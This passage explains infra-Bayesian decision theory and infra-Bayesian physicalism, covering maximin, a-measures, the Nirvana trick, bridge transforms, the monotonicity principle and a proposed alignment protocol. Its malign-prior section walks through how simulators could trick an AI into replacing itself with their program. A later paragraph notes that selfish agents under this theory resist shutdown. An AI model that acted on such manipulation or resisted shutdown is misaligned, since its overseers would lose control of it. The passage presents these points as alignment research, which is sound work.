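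The agent chooses its actions by maximin. Let C be a credal set of environments, U the agent's utility, and E(U; e, π) the expected utility of policy π in environment e. The value of C is the best worst-case result that any policy achieves:

V(C) = max over π of [ min over e in C of E(U; e, π) ]

The agent follows a policy π* that achieves this maximum. If the true environment e* belongs to C, the agent can't do worse there than in the worst environment in C:

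E(U; e*, π*) ≥ V(C)

This guarantee only requires the true environment e* to have the property that defines C. The agent does not need to know e*, or even be able to compute it.

For example, suppose the agent can bet on each bit or pass. A correct bet wins a point, a wrong one loses a point, and passing leaves the score unchanged. With the credal set for repeated bits, any fixed bet on an odd bit loses in the worst case, so the agent passes. It then bets that the even bit will match the odd bit before it, and wins one point per pair whatever the odd bits are.

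An agent can also have several credal sets and give each one a prior probability. With sets C₁ and C₂ and prior probabilities p₁ and p₂, it maximises

p₁ × (worst case in C₁) + p₂ × (worst case in C₂)

The agent is then a Bayesian about which properties the world has, and plans for the worst only within each set. Ideally it learns which property holds and ends up doing about as well as if it had known from the start. A regret bound for such an agent compares its performance with V(C), not with the highest expected reward in a fully known environment. The definitions do not show when an agent will learn in this way, so Kosoy and others had to prove it for particular kinds of environment. They published most of these results from 2024 onwards.

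### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Maximin causes problems when an agent makes a plan, observes something and then reconsiders. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with two games. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

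The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which game it is playing. Its credal set consists of the two games and all their mixtures. The expected utility in a mixture lies between those of the two games, so it is enough to check the games themselves:

| Says on heads | Says on tails | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
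| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up, which guarantees 0.5.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both games, so the agent has learned nothing about which one it is playing. A naive update applies Bayes' theorem to each member of the credal set separately and ignores what would have happened on tails. Saying "heads" now gets the agent 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets it 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent. It may well say "heads" and abandon its plan, although this halves the worst case from 0.5 to 0.25.

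An agent with a good update rule would still want to carry out its plan. This property is called dynamic consistency. The naive update lacks it because the two games differ in what they offer on tails, and the agent needs this information to see which game is the worse threat. An agent that says "tails" on tails secures half of 1 in COPY, or 0.5, and half of 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, or 0.25. Appel and Kosoy keep these off-history utilities and add them to what the agent can still get on heads, which also has a probability of one half:

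- If the agent says "heads", it gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25.
- If the agent says "tails", it gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.5.

The agent again prefers to say "tails".

### A-measures and the update rule

After an observation, the agent has to remember, for each environment, how probable the observation was and how much utility it had secured on histories that did not occur. Ordinary probability distributions cannot record this information, because they always add up to one and contain no utilities. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number that records the secured utility. A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its total can differ from one. The value of an a-measure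 is the expected utility under m, plus b.

Before the coin toss, each game's a-measure consists of an ordinary probability distribution m and a number b = 0. When the coin lands heads, m shrinks to a total of 0.5, all of it on heads, and b rises to 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

In general, the agent updates a set of a-measures in three steps:

1. It removes from each m all the histories that conflict with the observation.
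2. It adds to each b the expected utility of the histories it has just removed, given what it would have done in them.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a certain utility of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a certain utility of 1 has a worst-case value of 1.

Before the third step in the example, a guaranteed utility of 0 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.25, and a guaranteed utility of 1 has a worst-case value of 0.75. The agent therefore subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5. In the worst case, saying "heads" is now worth 0 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5.

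This rule is dynamically consistent because the first two steps only split the value of the original plan into two parts, and the third does not change which action is best. If the set contains just one probability distribution, the off-history utility cancels out in the third step, and the rule becomes Bayes' theorem.

The agent's beliefs now depend on its goals, unlike a Bayesian's, and also on what it would have done if things had turned out differently. Two agents can therefore start with the same hypotheses and see the same things but finish with different beliefs. If the agent in the example had planned to say "heads" on tails, the off-history utilities would have been 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On heads, its worst case would then have been 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so "heads" would have been the better choice.

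### Infradistributions as concave functionals

The infra-Bayesian counterpart of a probability distribution is an infradistribution. It is a set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions, and a credal set is a simple special case. Kosoy prefers a second definition, which does without the pairs. The main use of a probability distribution is to work out expected values, so mathematicians can also define it as a functional, which here means a rule that takes a function f and returns a number. For an infradistribution H, this number is the worst-case expected value:

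E_H(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [ m(f) + b ]

Here m(f) is the expected value of f under m. For an ordinary probability distribution, the functional is linear, so the expected value of an average of two functions is the average of their expected values. An infradistribution's functional only has to be concave, so the expected value of the average can be higher than the average of the expected values, but never lower. It is also monotonic, so a function that is larger everywhere never has a lower expected value.

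Kosoy's interval of 0.3 to 0.45 for the probability of heads shows why averaging bets can help. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.3, and one that pays 1 on tails has a worst-case value of 0.55, because the probability of tails may be as low as that. These values average 0.425, but half of each ticket pays 0.5 whichever side comes up. The functional is concave because hedging in this way can raise the worst-case value above the average.

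The two definitions are equivalent by Legendre–Fenchel duality. Every suitable set of a-measures gives a concave functional, and every suitable concave functional comes from such a set. Researchers can use whichever is easier for a given proof. The update rule is particularly short when written with functionals. To value an action after an observation, the agent combines the action's results on the observed histories with the planned results on all the others, applies the old functional to the combination, and rescales.

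### Older work on imprecise probability

Credal sets and maximin are much older than infra-Bayesianism. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from ambiguity, where they don't. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known theory of decisions under ambiguity in 1989, in which people have a closed convex set of probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism builds on this field, known as imprecise probability, but that Kosoy had only a vague idea of it when starting out.

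Economists had also run into the problem with updating. According to the economics paper *Ambiguity and awareness*, theories with sets of probabilities must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, unless they restrict which preferences people can have. Consequentialism means that after an observation, only the outcomes that are still possible matter. An infra-Bayesian agent gives this up, because it takes into account the utility it would have had on histories that did not occur.

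Kosoy has since acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. They described beliefs as rankings of actions and did not use a-measures or concave functionals. The same work contains a different rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and is not dynamically consistent in general. Kosoy sees the main new contribution as the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, and its consequences for decision theory and physicalism. This seems fair, since the decision rule and the update were already known, but economists had not used them to ask what an agent could learn about a world too complex for any of its hypotheses.

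### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box according to the policy it expects the player to follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning hypotheses cannot describe this dependence on the player's policy. An infra-Bayesian agent can at least have Knightian uncertainty about the prediction. Its credal set contains one environment where the predictor expected it to take only the opaque box and another where the predictor expected it to take both.

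This is not enough, because taking both boxes guarantees $1,000, while taking only the opaque box may yield nothing. Appel and Kosoy add what they call the Nirvana trick. If the agent ever does something other than what the predictor expected, it enters Nirvana, a state of unlimited reward. The table shows the payoffs with and without the trick:

| Choice | Predictor expected only the opaque box | Predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
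|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only the opaque box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With Nirvana, a wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be correct and takes only the opaque box. Its belief about wrong predictions is false, but it never finds out because the predictor does not make mistakes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time requires a slightly different hypothesis, in which a perfect prediction determines the contents of the box but a random error reverses them 1% of the time.

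The trick also works for counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that would pay expects $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, and one that would refuse gets nothing. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only the outcomes still possible will refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because it keeps track of the utility it would have received on tails.

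These are the choices recommended by updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had discussed this theory for years, but Kosoy says nobody had fully formalised it before infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy imagines an agent that plays such a game many times and has to learn how it works. If the agent's prior includes the hypothesis with the Nirvana trick, the agent eventually earns as much as an updateless agent would, provided the game meets a certain condition.

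Kosoy introduced unlimited reward as an arbitrary addition, but Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural way to get the same result. They allow credal sets to be empty and use an empty set to represent an event that the hypothesis rules out. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so an impossible event has unlimited utility. Appel now says that the trick "pops straight out" of the theory in its most elegant form.

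### Where the trick fails

The version with unlimited reward works only if the agent does not choose at random. If the agent tossed a coin to decide how many boxes to take, any definite prediction would be wrong half the time. Half an unlimited reward is still unlimited, so tossing a coin would seem infinitely good. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat any source of randomness as part of the environment. The agent can decide to use a random number generator, but its hypotheses may allow the generator to be biased or the predictor to read it. In another version, Nirvana is worth only the maximum ordinary reward forever after. This version is more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer decision problems.

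A different limit appears if the agent can see into both boxes. In this transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. Suppose the agent plans to leave it, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes. The predictor then leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets at most $1,000. Because the agent never sees a full box, it never shows that the prediction was wrong, and there is no Nirvana. The worst case is $1,000 even with the better plan, so the agent has no reason to prefer that plan.

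Appel and Kosoy call the missing condition pseudocausality, which means that the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. A game can also effectively meet this condition. For example, if the predictor's decision depends on what the player would do on seeing the second box empty, an agent that would then take only that box is safe, because a predictor that showed it an empty box would immediately turn out to be wrong.

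On AXRP, Kosoy described two ways around the limit. One gives situations that never occur a nonzero probability smaller than any positive real number, which complicates the mathematics a lot. The other adds noise. If the second box is full 1% of the time regardless of the prediction, the agent sometimes sees it full and can then disprove a wrong prediction. Having the agent occasionally act at random, as many learning algorithms do anyway, has a similar effect but slightly reduces its reward. Kosoy found both solutions "a little hacky".

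Kosoy also suggested that pseudocausality might be an acceptable test of which problems are fair. No decision theory can succeed in every game, because someone can always invent a game that punishes a particular kind of agent. But the transparent game is not obviously unfair. An agent with the better plan would do well against an accurate predictor, and the infra-Bayesian agent does worse because it allows for an error that the predictor never makes.

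### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Appel and Kosoy call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy", but they do not claim that such an adversary exists. Critics may object that the world is not adversarial, and that an agent which always plans for the worst will miss good opportunities. Appel and Kosoy reply that maximin only provides a lower limit on expected utility. An agent with no adversary will do better than this limit.

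The reply is correct, but it does not show that the agent does better than it would have with a less cautious rule. In COPY, the infra-Bayesian agent always says "tails" and gets 0.5 on average, whereas an agent that named the side it saw would get 1. Half of the available reward is a lot to give up for protection against REVERSE HEADS if the agent is in fact playing COPY.

How much the agent loses depends on what it leaves open. If it can assign probabilities to the two games, it can treat them as separate hypotheses and average over them like a Bayesian. It then names the side it saw if it considers COPY more likely than REVERSE HEADS. It needs maximin only where it has no usable probabilities, and the guarantee is stronger the more each hypothesis rules out. A hypothesis has to be broad enough to include the true environment, but a credal set that contains every possible environment guarantees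 nothing useful.

Maximin, or planning for the worst case, is already the standard solution in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In other settings, the case for it depends on what it allows theorists to prove. Kosoy takes a similar view of expected utility, and argues that the large body of theory built on it justifies it better than any set of axioms does. By that standard, infra-Bayesianism still needed many more results in 2021, when Kosoy and Appel had regret bounds only for some toy settings.

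## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021

The infra-Bayesian agents of 2020 could leave parts of the world undescribed, but like AIXI, they were not part of the world they modeled. Their hypotheses were about what they would observe after each action. In November 2021, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) introduced a different approach. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, and the agent looks for its own program in it.

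The underlying problem, which MIRI calls naturalized induction, is how an agent can learn about a world that contains it without assuming a fixed boundary between itself and its environment. Kosoy and Appel call an agent Cartesian if it assumes such a boundary.

### Bridge rules and the towel

The laws of physics describe particles and fields. To predict its own observations, an agent also needs bridge rules, which translate the physical description into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into physical events. For a robot, the rules must specify where in the universe its camera is, which electrons encode each pixel, and how a signal moves its arm. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take longer to state than the laws of physics.

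As a result, even a world with simple laws looks complicated to a Cartesian agent, which undermines its reason for preferring simple hypotheses. The agent also initially considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in space as a robot, because a rule for reading observations off the dust is about as long as a rule for reading them off a camera.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra length can matter even when data is plentiful. An ideal predictor with a simplicity prior needs only about a thousand bits' worth of errors to match a hypothesis a thousand bits long, and a robot with a camera receives far more data than that. But practical algorithms may need much more. In a standard regret bound for bandits, the time needed grows with the square of the information to be learned, and in the password game it grows exponentially. The few errors that remain may also be serious.

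Kosoy described one such error to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, but "all pixels are black" is a very short description in the language of the AI's observations, so the strange hypothesis is only slightly longer than the ordinary one. If it is ten bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the ordinary hypothesis's probability. That ratio holds until the towel lands, because both hypotheses make the same predictions up to then.

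A Cartesian agent also can't make proper use of theories about its own origin. People believe in evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use it to predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so it doesn't count a theory's explanation of that existence as evidence for the theory.

### Simulators and malign priors

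Bridge rules might even let outsiders manipulate an AI. Kosoy attributes this problem, known as the malign prior, to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Kosoy and Appel illustrate it with Kappa, a superintelligent Cartesian AI in our universe, and Mu, a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical universe, which wants to influence ours. The attack would work like this:

1. Mu simulates what Kappa sees and records the result somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons.
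2. Kappa compares two explanations of its observations. If it is in our universe, it needs long bridge rules to get from physics to its camera. If it is in Mu's simulation, it needs only a short rule for reading the spins.
3. Suppose the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter in total. Kappa's prior then favours it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Both hypotheses fit everything Kappa has seen, so its observations do not reduce this factor.
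4. At a moment of Mu's choosing, the simulation departs from reality. Kappa comes to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program that Mu has designed, and something terrible if it does not.
5. Kappa replaces itself. The prediction turns out to be false, but Mu's program is now in control.

According to Kosoy, limiting the AI to forecasts would not remove the danger, because the simulators could choose a forecast that leads people to do something irreversible.

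Kosoy told Filan that the problem sounds absurd but becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it. The argument depends on several strong assumptions. Kappa must weigh whole universes by the length of their descriptions, and it must understand the motives of agents in other universes well enough to predict what they would simulate. Nobody builds AI systems with an explicit prior of this kind, but the LTA starts from AIXI, which has one, so the problem matters for the theory even if it never affects a real machine.

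### Programs and physical states

A physicalist hypothesis links two sets, Γ and Φ. Each element of Γ is a "computational universe", which assigns an output to every program on a list. A program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. The agent needs both because it does not know every program's output in advance. Some programs never finish, but a computational universe can still assign them an output because no observation will ever contradict it.

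Φ contains the possible physical states of the universe, and a state can be a complete history. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.

The hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. For example, if a computer runs a program and shows the result on a screen, the number on the screen must match the program's output. Θ is a variant of a credal set. Its members are contributions, which resemble probability distributions but may sum to less than one, and it includes every smaller version of each member. Kosoy and Appel also replace utility with loss, which changes only the notation, so the agent minimises its worst-case expected loss.

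The agent then has to work out which programs the universe is running. Informally, Kosoy says the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform makes this precise. It takes a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state, and returns a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts. If a program has the same output in every universe in α, then the physical facts determine that output and the program is running.

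A contribution θ over such triples belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. Let s be any function that maps computational universes to computational universes. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leave α and x as they are, discard the triples in which s(y) is outside α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ, whichever function s is.

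The second condition tests whether the facts in α are really open. If α allows a program to have a different output, Θ must allow that output together with the same physical state.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one physical fact, whether a lamp is on. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The program is running if α is {0} or {1}, and not running if α is {0, 1}.

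In the simplest case, a computer runs the program and switches the lamp on exactly when the output is 1. The triple (1, {0, 1}, on) would mean that the program isn't running. It fails because changing the output to 0 stays inside α and gives "output 0, lamp on", which Θ excludes. The triple (1, {1}, on) passes because 0 is outside α, so that change is discarded under the second condition, and the program must therefore be running.

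If a coin toss controls the lamp instead, changing the program's output does not affect the lamp. A contribution with α = {0, 1} now passes, so the program may not be running.

Kosoy and Appel prove a formula for all cases between these two. The highest probability that the program is not running is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the lamp's behaviour under output 0 and under output 1. For a lamp, d is simply the difference between the two probabilities that it is on:

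| What controls the lamp | Chance it is on if the output is 0 | Chance it is on if the output is 1 | d | Highest probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The program, through a faulty connection | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The lamp with the faulty connection behaves as if the program controlled it 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, a random device controls it and switches it on in two cases out of three.

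IBP needs infra-Bayesianism because the calculation only works if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. If the output were certain to be 1 under Θ, no contribution with α = {0, 1} could pass the test, and the program would count as running even when the coin controlled the lamp. Replying to a commenter, Kosoy explained that with ordinary probability distributions the transform treats more or less all programs as always running.

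The agent also has to transform each hypothesis separately before combining them. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The program is running under both hypotheses. If the agent mixed the hypotheses in equal parts first, the lamp could be on half the time whatever the output was, and the transform would no longer imply that the program was running.

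### How the agent finds itself

An agent's source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. A programming technique called quining gives the agent access to its own code. If the universe runs this program on a certain history, the agent exists and has experienced that history.

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent does this without a bridge rule, by considering what its program could do on seeing one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the program with a red room as input, and the agent should expect to see one.

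In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a universe that runs the agent once on a given history is equivalent to one that runs it 80 times. Kosoy argues that nobody could define the number of copies anyway. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires. An agent that sees a red room in one place and a green room in another still has two different experiences.

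When the agent compares policies, it also has to decide which runs of its program it is responsible for. If it took responsibility for what it did in simulations that gave it false memories, it could never trust its memory, and so could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore count only histories that the agent has lived through, meaning that the universe also ran its program at every earlier step. A history still counts if the agent goes to sleep during it, because the sequence of actions and observations continues when the agent wakes up. They call this definition tentative.

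The towel is not much of a problem for a physicalist agent. The camera is a complicated object with no special place in physics, so a law that changed when its pixels went black would take an extremely long description. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the shortest exception of this kind would add about as many bits as there are in the agent's own source code. This protects the agent well if its code is long, but they note that an intelligent agent with limited computing power may have fairly short code.

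The simulators lose their main advantage too, because the true hypothesis no longer needs bridge rules. Simulation hypotheses remain possible, but they should not be overwhelmingly more likely than the truth. Kosoy and Appel hope that an AI could then defend itself by looking for consensus among its plausible hypotheses. Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would tend to agree, so an AI would not become convinced that it was in a simulation if its user, with the same evidence, was unconvinced. They have not proved either claim.

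A Cartesian agent might in principle discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses. AIXI can't, because the hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's own source code, which is infinitely long. Kosoy thinks an agent could perhaps do so if it had a computer on which to run short versions of itself, but she was still somewhat confused about this in 2022.

### Losses that depend only on computations

A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a simple and alien goal, may do best to model the universe as quantum fields. It then needs a rule for finding paperclips among the fields, which is another bridge rule with the same problems. For example, a hypothesis under which the fine-structure constant doubles once all paperclips are red would have only a slightly longer description than ordinary physics.

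Kosoy and Appel avoid this by making the agent's loss depend only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent cares about the inputs to its own program, and might want the universe to run that program with the inputs it would receive during a nice bath. A diamond maximiser starts from a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, and wants the universe to run the computations that simulate a world full of diamonds under that theory. The method does not yet cover theories of physics that involve chance.

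The agent can therefore care about things it never observes, which AIXI cannot do. Two agents with different sensors can also have the same loss function, and this would make it easier for an AI to adopt its user's goals.

In exchange, the agent has to treat a simulation of something as equivalent to the thing itself. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one, and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function could hardly distinguish them. Some people will find this liberating because they no longer have to ask whether we live in a simulation, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants real diamonds rather than simulated ones.

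### The monotonicity principle

In all three lamp examples, the bridge transform allows the program to be running. Even when a coin controls the lamp, the triples with α = {0} or {1} pass the test. An agent can never be certain that a program is not running, although it can be certain that one is.

Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might leave something out. A description in terms of tennis balls can be refined into one in terms of atoms, then quantum fields. A still finer description might reveal features that depend on further programs. Kosoy and Appel wanted the agent's uncertainty to shrink as its description becomes more detailed, which would be impossible if a rough description had already ruled those programs out.

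The agent judges each policy by its worst case, so it gains nothing by trying to stop a program from running. Suppose program B simulates a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if B runs and 0 if it does not. If the agent leaves on a computer that is running B, its loss is 10. If it unplugs the computer, B may still be running in some undiscovered feature of the universe, so its worst-case loss is also 10. Reducing the number of copies of B would not lower the loss either, because IBP does not count copies.

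The agent therefore behaves as if its loss never increased when more programs ran, whatever loss function it started with. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement the monotonicity principle. Kosoy gave commenters the example of a selfish agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. It may prefer either room, but being in neither must be its worst outcome and being in both its best.

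For selfish agents, Kosoy and Appel propose the following loss:

Loss = min over the histories the agent experiences of [ max over the ways each history could continue of L ]

Here L is the ordinary loss for a complete life. Only the agent's best-off copy counts, so if one copy lives a complete life with a loss of 2 and another lives one with a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2. If its only copy dies early, the agent gets the loss of the worst way that life could have continued. Death is therefore always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

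Most people would disagree with this agent. They can imagine worlds so full of suffering that it would be better if nothing existed, and they would unplug program B.

Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses to the problem of monotonicity. The first, which they found most plausible, is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure for them to be, and the theory may need an addition to describe them. The second is that the formalism may be wrong. The third is that people who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may be expressing doubt that death is the end. The fourth is that the principle may be right, and people should accept its odd consequences. A year later, Kosoy still regarded monotonicity as the strongest objection to IBP and wrote that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

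Kosoy and Appel also considered how much harm the principle would do if an AI learned a user's goals and pursued them in this form. They expected the results to be close to what the user wanted in all probable cases. The AI might choose a terrible future over no future at all, but something would already have gone badly wrong if those were the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, although it would usually have no reason to. An exception is an AI that has to compromise between several users, which could give each user a separate world while failing to detect that one user's world contained atrocities against another. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

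### The repair of 2025

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removed the principle by changing the bridge transform, and credited Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The new version, the conservative bridge transform, keeps only the contributions to the old one that leave as many computational facts open as possible, then adds whatever is needed to turn these into a valid belief. When a coin controls the lamp, only α = {0, 1} remains, so the agent is certain that the program is not running. In the other example, the loss after unplugging the computer falls from 10 to 0, provided nothing else in the agent's hypothesis depends on B.

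An agent can now object to the existence of a program. For instance, it can use rough estimates to avoid simulating a suffering person in detail. Ogren notes that this caution could interfere with learning if the agent became too reluctant to run computations. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies, not just the best-off one.

Under the new transform, an agent draws a strange conclusion from ignorance. Suppose there are two computational universes and one physical state, and the agent has no idea how they are related. The old transform allows every possibility. Under the new one, the agent is confident that nothing physical depends on which computational universe is correct. If it then learns enough to rule out the second computational universe, it concludes that the physical facts do determine which one is correct, a possibility it had previously excluded.

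Kosoy and Appel considered a fix of this kind in 2021. They called it cheap and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn, because it did not fit with refining a hypothesis. Ogren's example confirms part of the problem. It is hard to tell whether the fix damages learning without a theory of how physicalist agents learn.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proved basic properties of the bridge transform. It also showed that translating an ordinary Cartesian hypothesis into the new framework leaves each policy's loss unchanged, as long as nobody simulates the agent elsewhere. But it contained no loss or regret bounds, although faster learning was one of the main reasons to get rid of bridge rules. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan what a very simple bound might look like. If a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from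 the start.

Kosoy spent most of the following year on bandits and made little progress on IBP's open problems. In 2025 Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in IBP. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning that accounts for traps. It requires the agent to learn the outputs of programs, which the agent can then use to plan. The agent can learn these outputs fairly safely if running the programs has no harmful side effects. The definition does not require it to find out which physical hypothesis is true, because the necessary experiments might be fatal.

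### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a natural test for a theory of how observers fit into physics. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of any single measurement, but physicists disagree about what happens during the measurement. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the quantum state collapses to match the result. In the many-worlds interpretation, the state never collapses and every result occurs in some branch of the universe, so it is unclear why an observer should expect some results more than others.

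In the 2022 interview, Kosoy sketched a different answer, in which every measurable quantity has a value and its probabilities follow the Born rule. The theory doesn't specify how different quantities are correlated, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the correlations. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the fewest programs run, so the agent plans as if the universe did as little computing as the Born rule allows. Kosoy believed this would reproduce the normal predictions of quantum mechanics with a single world, except in unusual experiments on the observer, but had checked only some simple cases.

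In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), Yegreg worked out the details with Kosoy's help. In the model, an agent with a policy and a memory tape interacts with a quantum environment for a fixed number of steps, and the two evolve together without wavefunction collapse. Yegreg then used the bridge transform to find which histories the universe runs the agent on.

The simplest version of Kosoy's claim turned out to be false. The universe can run the agent on two incompatible histories, so there can be more than one world. The probability that the universe does not run the agent on a given history can also differ from the Copenhagen value. Yegreg thought both differences might disappear if the agent had very many possible actions, but did not prove it.

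A weaker result does hold. Because the original transform always allows a program to be running, Yegreg looked at the highest probability that the agent does not experience any history in a given set. This probability is close to one if the Copenhagen interpretation makes the set very unlikely, and close to zero if it makes the set very likely. The two interpretations therefore agree about what an agent should almost never or almost always see, although they can disagree about a single event with a middling probability.

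Yegreg found a similar pattern for decisions. A policy's losses can differ between the two interpretations, and the difference may last if one early choice affects everything afterwards. The difference shrinks over the long run if the agent can always get from any state to any other. Yegreg left one oddity for further work. The agent may be more likely to experience the beginning of a history than any of its continuations, as if some branches of the universe disappeared.

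Kosoy later called this work a milestone because it had not been obvious that the theory would pass the test. The result needs checking again because it uses the original bridge transform. It might fail that check, since Yegreg's construction requires that a finer description of the physical world narrow the agent's beliefs about computations, and in 2021 Kosoy and Appel expected a fix like Ogren's to break that property. Kosoy has since renamed IBP "formal computational realism".

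### Recognising agents, and Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy also uses IBP to define a measure of how much of an agent a program is. If p is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution does at least as well as the program by a given loss function, the program's physicalist intelligence is −log p. With base-2 logarithms, a program that only one in 1,024 random policies matches or beats has an intelligence of 10. The measure also depends on a prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel suggest one that favours simplicity. They leave open whether physicalist intelligence has an upper limit.

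Using the measure on people would require finding out which loss function they are minimising. A high score for some goal proves little, because every behaviour is optimal for some goal. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued on similar grounds that behaviour alone cannot reveal what somebody wants, but Kosoy disagrees in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

Kosoy's most ambitious plan for IBP is an alignment protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to make an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It was originally called PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, after its steps. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from running, works out which of them is its user, infers what the user wants, and helps to bring it about. About a year after the 2021 post, Kosoy considered this the most promising direction for solving alignment.

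Each step depends on something IBP is supposed to provide. The bridge transform has to identify which programs the universe is running, the measure of intelligence has to pick out the agents among them and their goals, and the AI has to be able to adopt a person's loss function as its own. The user and the AI must also agree about which programs are running, or they will not be minimising the same loss. The protocol would be especially vulnerable to malign simulators, who could try to impersonate the AI's creators.

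The 2025 repair removed one obstacle, which was that an AI bound by the monotonicity principle could not fully share the goals of a user who wanted to prevent suffering. But physicalist agents did not yet have regret bounds, which Ogren describes as essential for proving that an agent is safe and aligned. Physicalist Superimitation is therefore still a hypothesis about what a finished theory would allow, and nobody can yet use it to build an AI.

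## The 2022 argument over publishing alignment theory

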